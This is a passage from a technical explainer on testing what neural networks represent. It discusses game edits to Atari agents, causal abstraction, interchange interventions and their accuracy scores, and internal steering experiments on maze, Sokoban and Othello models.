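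The result for enemies depended on the type of map. Maps made by masking whole objects showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its importance, even in ordinary play. In maps made by blurring parts of the picture, closer enemies were somewhat more important, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only the enemy with the most data kept a clear correlation, of −0.13. Most of the original correlation probably came from something else that varies with distance in ordinary play.

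None of the three claims held up as stated. This result concerns inferences from maps more than the agents themselves. The Breakout experiment measured the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some places. In Amidar, the false scores did change how the agent played, so the displayed number affects it somehow. The experiments also didn't test the 46 published claims one by one, so the failure of these three doesn't give a failure rate for the rest.

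### A broken link or an unfamiliar game?

An agent that has only seen its score rise may play badly when the score changes erratically, whether or not it uses the score to navigate. The same objection applies to Pong, where the agents may have failed because they relied on the opponent's paddle or because they cope badly with anything new.

Blüml and colleagues themselves raise this objection to earlier tests that made games harder. They write that a drop in performance does not imply that an agent learned the wrong thing, because it "could stem from bad adaptation capabilities". They therefore use changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder. To check this, they had people practise the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 more. If people do as well or better after the change, added difficulty is a poor explanation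 for the agents' collapse.

The human results for Pong are weak support for this answer. People averaged −15.2 on the original, not far above random play, so they had little room to get worse. The apparent 55% improvement is only three points, and the percentage is large because the formula divides by their small starting lead over random play. Everyone also played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. A sample instruction page for another game tells the player what the change is, which nobody could do for the networks.

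Even a perfect human study would leave a gap, because a change that people find easy may still be unfamiliar to a network. The same paper includes changes that leave the rules of play alone, and some of these are just as damaging:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: colour the agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: colour the paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
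| Space Invaders: move the shields three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Turning the boxer red hurt PPO's performance about as much as freezing the opponent in Pong, so the size of the drop in Pong can't show that the broken link caused it. Failures like these have been counted as evidence that agents rely on superficial cues. In a sense they are, but an agent that has only ever controlled a boxer of one colour has had no chance to learn that colour doesn't matter. The new colour may also make an object harder to see, because PPO receives the picture in grey.

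Changes to how a game works can have the same effect without removing any misleading cue. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues disabled one of the boxer's arms. PPO's score fell from 90.9 to 1.9, although an agent trained with the arm disabled reached 82.2. Learning to use both arms was not a flaw in the original agent. Human scores fell too, so this change would fail the later paper's test for a simplification.

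### What would rule out unfamiliarity?

Breaking the link in two different ways gives some evidence about whether an agent relies on the shortcut. The hidden opponent moves as usual but is no longer visible, while the frozen opponent stays visible but its movement changes. An agent that struggles only with a missing object should cope with the frozen opponent, and one that struggles only with unusual movement should cope with the hidden one. Failing both tests therefore fits the shortcut better than either explanation, although an agent that fails after almost any change would also fail both.

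Training a new agent on the altered game tests whether the game is still playable. Delfosse and colleagues did this in *HackAtari* with PPO:

| Training | Test | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | Ordinary Pong | 16.0 |
| Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | −12.6 |
| Frozen opponent | Frozen opponent | 18.1 |

The frozen version is clearly playable, so difficulty doesn't explain the −12.6. Playability isn't clear for some other variations. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys or by climbing to rescue a young kangaroo. With the monkeys and other dangers removed, the original agent scored 0, but so did an agent trained on that version. The original agent may have scored 0 simply because the points it knew how to earn were gone.

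The same change can have very different effects on agents that learned from the same game. IMPALA had never seen a frozen opponent either, yet it kept most of its score, probably because it can follow the ball without relying on the opponent. It often does badly in unfamiliar games. It lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison, and a red boxer ruined its play completely. Two agents that Blüml and colleagues trained with PPO on simplified pictures, which keep the objects and remove the background, also did fairly well in the changed Pong. They scored 18 and 19 in ordinary Pong and 12 against the frozen opponent.

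Delfosse and colleagues also repaired the shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects that their decision-tree agent receives. The agent trained this way played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. This shows that the ball alone provides enough information, but the agent was bound to pass the test, because hiding an object it never receives doesn't change its input. Another of their repairs is a more useful comparison, because the agent could still see the opponent and so could have relied on it. They gave this agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and observed that it mastered the game without relying on the opponent.

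A rule change that leaves the link intact would be a more direct control. The HackAtari collection already has versions of Pong in which the ball drifts up, down, left or right. The opponent still follows the ball, so its paddle remains a good guide to the ball's height. If an agent copes with the drift but not with the frozen opponent, general unfamiliarity becomes a much weaker explanation for the failure. If both changes are equally harmful, the original result gives little evidence about the shortcut. The 2025 comparison used only the frozen opponent for Pong. The drift is not a perfect control either, because it would also mislead an agent that predicts the ball's path from its speed and direction.

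Recording where the agent moves its paddle would help even more. Suppose the opponent is frozen at a height of 60 and the ball arrives at 150. An agent that copies the opponent should move to about 60, while a confused agent has no reason to go there. The two errors produce the same score, because the agent misses the ball either way. If the experimenter froze the opponent at a random height each time, the opponent's height and the ball's would be nearly unrelated, and a regression could estimate how much the agent responds to each. Ordinary Pong has almost none of this independent variation.

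### When a legal edit is better

Pong is a good case for breaking a rule. The screen shows the heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, a new agent can learn the altered game, and an agent that uses the shortcut would make a predictable mistake. Keeping the rule would mean searching ordinary games for moments when the two heights differ. Most of the gaps would be too small to make an agent miss, and the larger ones would often come from unusual shots, which have side effects of their own.

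Legal edits are better when a control edit can match their side effects. Moving one wall in section 5's small maze lengthened the mouse's route but left the maze loop-free, which was the familiar kind, so another wall change could serve as a control. Adding a loop or letting the mouse walk through a wall would separate more quantities but make any poor performance harder to interpret. The same problem arises when deleting a chess piece leaves an illegal position, or when an experimenter gives a network activations it would never produce itself.

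A drop in performance after the edit could mean that the agent relied on the link between the two quantities, or that the edited game was unfamiliar. If performance holds up, as IMPALA's nearly did, the agent evidently can manage without the link. A single rule-breaking edit is therefore better at showing that an agent doesn't need a shortcut than at showing that it uses one. Even an agent that doesn't need the shortcut may use the opponent's paddle in ordinary games and switch to the ball only when the two disagree.

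Legal edits are also better for predicting what an agent will do in the unmodified game. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent that copies it will keep winning at ordinary Pong. Freezing the opponent matters if someone wants to know what the agent has learned or plans to use it against an opponent that moves differently.

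## How does causal abstraction state the problem, and do changes inside the network avoid it?

An experimenter may be able to separate two quantities inside the network even when no edit to the board can separate them. Suppose a network records "White's rook attacks Black's queen" in one group of activations and "Black's queen attacks White's rook" in another. Changing only the first group would alter one record without the other, which no edit to the board can do when the two pieces share an open file. But it is hard to know what a group of activations records. *Causal abstraction* is a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. It also provides a test: change the system and check whether the algorithm predicts the result.

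### A network, an algorithm and a map

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, set out the central requirement for causal models in general. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed it for neural networks. Their version has four parts:

1. The *low-level model* is the network. Its variables are the input numbers and the activations, and a formula computes each activation from earlier ones. An intervention replaces a formula with a fixed value, as in section 2.
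2. The *high-level model* is the proposed algorithm. It has only a few variables, such as "rook attacks queen", and one can intervene on them in the same way.
3. The *map* gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and states which high-level value each setting of the group stands for. Groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to none.
4. The *requirement* is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

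In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and Solve gives the values of all its variables. The function τ translates those values into the algorithm's terms, and ω translates the intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation. Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that this rule and several later variants are cases of one general consistency condition.

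Geiger and colleagues check the equation exhaustively for a small, hand-built network. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine an input with an intermediate result from another, and 531,441 ways to take both intermediate results from other inputs. The network and the algorithm agree in every case. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for chess, so an experimenter has to choose a sample of interventions.

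The framework can also describe a rule-coupled confound. Let the low-level model be the board and its rules, and let the high-level model have two variables, "rook attacks queen" and "queen attacks rook along a file or rank". Rubenstein and colleagues require every high-level intervention to correspond to at least one low-level intervention. No board has the first variable at 1 and the second at 0, so setting them to those values corresponds to no low-level intervention. Geiger and colleagues' map also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, but these two depend on the same squares.

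A high-level model is therefore correct only relative to a list of permitted interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. People can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch or cover the window, so the model includes only removals. They note that their results on when a simpler model is exact would fail if they allowed more interventions. Someone who edits chess positions also has a list of permitted interventions, and changing the network's activations would add to it.

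### Borrowing a value from another position

An *interchange intervention* uses activation patching to test the algorithm's prediction of the network's output. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the *base*, but replaces one group of activations with their values from another input, the *source*. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the algorithm, giving one variable the value it has on the source, and compares the two outputs.

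Jenner and colleagues used the corrupted puzzle as the source when they patched Leela, but they measured how far the odds of the correct move fell rather than predicting the network's output from an algorithm.

The four positions from section 5 show how much depends on the source. White's pawn is on a2 or b2 and Black's queen is on a8 or c8, with everything else fixed. Suppose a network answers "good for White" only when the rook attacks the queen. Two algorithms could produce this behaviour:

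- The *threat algorithm* works out whether the rook attacks the queen, stores the result and reports it.
- The *file algorithm* works out whether the a-file is open, meaning that a2 to a7 are empty, and stores that. Later it checks whether the queen is on the a-file, and it answers "good" if both are true.

The two algorithms give the same answer on all four boards, so no comparison of the network's ordinary answers on these boards can tell them apart. An interchange intervention might. Take the position with the pawn on a2 and the queen on a8 as the base, where the answer is "not good", and replace the activations that hold the stored result:

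| Source | Rook attacks queen in source | File open in source | Threat algorithm's prediction | File algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn on b2, queen on a8 | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |
| Pawn on b2, queen on c8 | 0 | 1 | Not good | Good |
| Pawn on a2, queen on c8 | 0 | 0 | Not good | Not good |

The algorithms make different predictions only for the source with the pawn on b2 and the queen on c8. The file algorithm takes "file open" from the source but reads the queen's square, a8, from the base. It therefore predicts "good", although neither the base nor the source is good for White.

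If a researcher keeps the queen on a8 in every source, the two quantities again change together, as in a change table with two identical columns, and the results will agree perfectly with whichever algorithm the researcher had in mind. The choice of input pairs determines which hypotheses the experiment can tell apart, even when the changes are made inside the network.

### Scoring many pairs

The usual summary is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For a set D of pairs (b, s), a variable X and its group of activations Π, it is

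(1/|D|) Σ [H(b, with X from s) = N(b, with Π from s)],

where H is the algorithm, N is the network, and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

This number can overstate how well an algorithm describes the network. The four chess positions make 16 ordered pairs, including each position with itself. If the network follows the file algorithm, the threat algorithm still predicts its output correctly in 12 of them, or 75%. It fails only when the file is open in the source and the queen's file differs between source and base. Even activations that have no effect on the output would score 10 out of 16, because the expected output for most pairs is the same as the base's. Restricting the test to the four pairs where the two algorithms predict different outputs would lower the threat algorithm's score from 75% to 0%.

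*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this accuracy to benchmark methods that locate variables inside language models. One of its tasks is adding two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more.

Their example uses 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base carries a one and the source doesn't, so replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The pair also distinguishes the carry from some alternatives, since replacing activations that held the sum of the ones digits would give 37, and replacing activations that held the whole answer would give 77.

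Another pair they mention, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, can't do this:

| What the replaced activations hold | 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 | 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 |
|---|---|---|
| The carried one | 32 | 82 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 37 | 82 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 82 |

In the second pair, the two sums have the same tens digits and the same last digit in the answer, so a swap is less likely to disturb anything besides the carry. But matching the source to the base too closely also removes the differences that would separate the rivals. The benchmark uses equal numbers of matched pairs like this one and random pairs. In about half of the random pairs, the correct carry makes no difference to the answer.

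In their multiple-choice task, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. The question pairs are designed to separate these two variables. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source uses P to S and the second is correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the letter of the second choice in the base. Replacing the letter instead should make it answer Q. If both questions used A to D, the predicted answer would be B for both replacements.

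These are some of the scores for Llama-3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters:

| Variable | Trained directions, average over layers | Trained directions, best layer | Whole vector, average over layers | Whole vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Position of the answer | 77% | 91% | 46% | 68% |
| Carried one | 54% | 65% | 35% | 45% |

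"Whole vector" means replacing all the activations at one place in the network. "Trained directions" refers to *distributed alignment search*, which looks for combinations of activations that maximize accuracy on training pairs. If none of those pairs separates two variables, accuracy gives no basis for choosing one variable over the other.

Replacing the whole vector scores 100% for the answer letter, so a good score does not prove that a method has isolated a variable. In some layer, this replacement produces the source's letter, presumably because the model has already computed its answer there. For the carried 1, Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of success in Llama and none in a second model, Gemma-2. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

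### What can go wrong behind a perfect score

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested interchange intervention accuracy in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with known high-level explanations, including a simulated gas and a processor chip, and compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. In each of six further experiments, they planted a specific error in an explanation, and interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six errors.

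One reason is that the accuracy score depends only on the final output, so the values in between can be wrong. Another is that the score doesn't test the experimenter's assumption that activations outside the map don't affect the output. For the chess network, the map might cover "rook attacks queen" and leave out activations that record the rook's moves. If those also affect the output, the algorithm is incomplete, even if every swap in the sample turned out as predicted.

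Méloux and colleagues address this by also disturbing the unmapped variables and checking whether the output changes. Their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, does this and caught all six errors, but it missed two without the disturbances. However, random noise can push a system into states it would not normally enter. In one experiment, this raised the error of a valid explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the invalid one.

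They also found that the number of random interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation depends mainly on how often it fails. If an explanation fails on 1% of pairs, it takes about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An experimenter who knows the likely rival explanation can build a pair on which the two explanations disagree, as with the queen on c8, and may need only that pair.

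### One threat, several effects

Causal abstraction also requires that if two low-level settings v₁ and v₂ have the same high-level value, so that τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then their effects also have the same high-level value. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the *abstract invariance condition* in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*.

Suppose an algorithm has a variable for the number of black pieces that White attacks. On one board, White's rook attacks an undefended queen. On another, it attacks a pawn that another pawn protects. The variable equals one on both boards. A network that plays decent chess will rate White's chances much higher because of the first attack but barely higher because of the second, so setting the variable to one has no single effect. Total cholesterol in section 2 has the same problem.

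Splitting the variable can help. The boards grouped under "threatens an undefended queen" are more alike than those grouped under "one threat", though a network may still treat some of them differently. If the splitting continues until every board has its own value, the condition holds automatically, but the algorithm is no simpler than the board.

Some totals satisfy the condition. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an average can replace its components in a linear model if each component has the same total effect on the outcomes. This requirement closely resembles proportional aggregation from section 2, and it is about as unlikely to hold for threats as it was for moves.

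Xia and Bareinboim accept that people will go on using variables that lose relevant information, and they give such interventions a definite meaning. They treat a high-level intervention as a mixture of all the low-level ones it could stand for, weighted by how often each occurs in the circumstances. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. The first company's cheap customers have the good plan four times out of five, and the second company's have it one time out of five. The effect of "a cheap plan" is then

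0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The model sets the two companies to be equally common, which makes the overall figure 0.5. (The paper gives 0.596, because its final calculation weights them 70 to 30.)

The company now affects whether a claim succeeds even when the type of plan stays fixed, although in the detailed model it matters only through the plan. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow to the causal diagram.

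The same happens with threats. Suppose a threat to an undefended queen raises a network's value by 0.5 and a threat to a protected pawn doesn't change it. If the queen is the target in 20% of single threats in beginners' games and 5% in grandmasters' games, "one threat" is worth 0.10 on average in the first collection and 0.025 in the second. Both averages are correct for the same network, but neither describes its response to any particular threat. Averaging over the mixture of threats is therefore useful for prediction but much less useful for finding out what the network represents.

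### Deciding beforehand what counts as an intervention

When a swap doesn't have the predicted effect, the researcher can always reply that it wasn't a proper intervention on the concept, perhaps because the activations also held something else. The reply may be true, but if the researcher gives it after every failure, no swap can count as evidence against the hypothesis.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) makes this point with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes too. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until the data match her prediction, and she takes this as confirmation.

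By Sofia's standard, any model that fits the ordinary observations passes every possible experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues list four attractive conditions for a rule that decides which actions count as which interventions, and prove that any rule satisfying all four is circular in the same way. A usable rule therefore has to violate at least one condition. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify this rule, so the experimenter has to state it separately.

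Game edits have an advantage over changes to activations because the rules determine what an edit does to every derived quantity on the list. An experimenter can therefore use the change table to reject edits before running the agent. Rejecting a pawn move because it also gives the rook seven moves isn't circular, since the reason doesn't depend on the network's response. Activations have no such rules, so the closest equivalent is to choose the group of activations, the input pairs and the predicted outputs in advance, then count every failure against the hypothesis.

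### Separating linked quantities inside the network

Sometimes an internal change avoids a rule-coupled confound. In section 5's imaginary network, an attack on the queen was worth 0.58, an attack on White's rook −0.03, and each rook move 0.01. Moving the pawn from a2 to b2 changed all three quantities at once.

Suppose this network stores each quantity in its own activations and adds up the effects later. The experimenter runs it with the pawn on a2, but replaces the activations for "rook attacks queen" with those from the position with the pawn on b2. The value rises by 0.58. The rook's moves and the attack on the rook keep their values from the base run, so the experimenter has measured an effect that no legal pair of boards with the queen on the a-file could isolate.

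This depends on the network representing the quantities separately, and little in the rules would lead it to do so. Because the two attacks always coincide on a file or rank, a network could store one fact, "these two attack each other", and use it for both. A swap would then change both, and a probe trained only on such positions could not detect this, because the two concepts would have identical labels. Sources with a queen attacking the rook along a diagonal would help, so the experimenter again has to find suitable boards.

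Storing a quantity more than once causes the opposite problem. If the experimenter replaces only one copy, later layers receive conflicting information about, for example, whether the queen is under attack. The measured effect may then be too small, or the network may do something it would never do in a game. The timing of the swap also matters, because it doesn't change anything the network has already computed from the old value.

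Interchange interventions reduce the danger of unfamiliar activations, because every borrowed value comes from a real input, but they don't remove it. "Rook attacks queen" and "no attack on the rook" are each familiar, but they have never occurred together on a file, so the later layers weren't trained on the combination. The effect of 0.58 is meaningful in the imaginary network because its effects add. An experimenter would have to test whether the effects in a real network also add.

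### The maze agent's cheese channels

Mini and colleagues made both kinds of internal change, borrowed and handmade, in the network that controls the mouse from section 1. They looked about halfway through it, where there are 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. They picked out 11 channels by eye, choosing ones with high activations near the cheese.

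If these channels record where the cheese is, replacing them with values from another maze should matter only when the cheese is somewhere else in that maze. The team tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split:

| Source of the 11 channels | Share of cases where the most likely action changed |
|---|---|
| A maze with the cheese in a different place | 40% |
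| A maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% |

The same-place swap is a good control edit for activations. It disturbs the channels about as much as the swap being tested and brings in walls from a different maze, but it does not change the target concept. The gap between 40% and 11% is therefore decent evidence that the channels affect behaviour through the position of the cheese.

The 11% would be zero if these channels contributed only cheese position. Two sets of activations with the same high-level value had different effects, which violates the invariance condition. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through something other than cheese position. Information about the walls is an obvious candidate.

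The 40% does not measure accuracy, because moving the cheese often leaves the best action at a decision square unchanged, and this mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. Measuring accuracy would require comparing each altered choice with what the network does when the cheese really is at the new place in the original maze.

The team also tried to steer the mouse without any source maze. They removed the cheese and set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. They measured success by the probability of each step along the direct route to the target, averaged as a geometric mean so that long routes don't automatically score lower:

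| Change | Average score in 13-by-13 mazes |
|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55, set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
| One activation in each of the 11 channels, set to +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Putting the real cheese on the target square | Higher than either |

The difference between the first two scores compounds with each step. The mouse would walk a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per step and 2.6% of the time at 0.695. Both percentages are low because the measure counts only direct walks and the mouse samples its moves.

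Mini and colleagues take the fact that real cheese works better than their changes as a sign that the network has other ways of tracking it. This would be the problem of several copies, since their change updates 11 channels and leaves any others indicating no cheese. That is probably part of the explanation, but the changes were also crude. The team chose the sizes +5.5 and +1.0 because they worked well, and one activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide, so it can't always distinguish neighbouring squares. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations that the network has processed many times.

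Steering still has an advantage over many other internal changes. An unfamiliar activation could easily confuse the mouse, but confusion would not send it to the place the experimenter chose. It is less clear whether the activation represents "cheese is here" or "go here", which usually coincide in ordinary mazes. Steering in an empty maze works under both readings, so it does not distinguish them.

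Unlike moving the cheese, the internal change doesn't alter the picture of the maze. But it does change path length if the network calculates the route from these channels, because later layers will then calculate a route to the new target. Whether that counts as a side effect depends on the hypothesis, as in section 2.

### Plans in Sokoban and discs in Othello

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues tried to change an agent's whole plan, which is harder than changing a single position. The agent played Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later move there and which way it would push a box. They then built levels with a short route and a longer one. Adding the probes' directions to the activations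 made the network represent the longer route, and the agent usually took it.

As with the mouse, the evidence is good because the experimenters predicted a specific and otherwise unattractive choice. The walls and boxes are the same in both runs. But the squares of a route are coupled, since marking one as part of the plan makes sense only if the squares before and after it are marked to connect with it. The experimenters had to discourage the short route and encourage the long one together, so the result is better evidence that the agent uses the plan as a whole than it is for a claim about any one square.

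Othello offers the clearest case for working inside the network, because no change to OthelloGPT's list of moves can flip one disc by itself. The 2026 experiment in section 4 compared a probe's readings after different moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues instead changed the network's activations until a probe reported that a chosen disc had the other colour. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. On average, the predictions contained more than two errors per board without the change and far fewer than one with it.

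They made the change in several successive layers, which reduces the risk that a later layer restores the old colour from the move list. The method also worked on altered boards that could not arise in any legal game, a result that looking up memorised games could not produce. The network apparently computes legal moves from its record of the discs, even when that record contradicts the move list.

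Flipping a disc in the network's internal record of the board still changes everything that the rules derive from that disc, including which lines it completes and which moves are legal. This doesn't matter when testing whether the network uses its record of the board. But it confounds a test of whether the network represents the number of legal moves, just as flipping a real disc would, because both flips change that number by the same amount.
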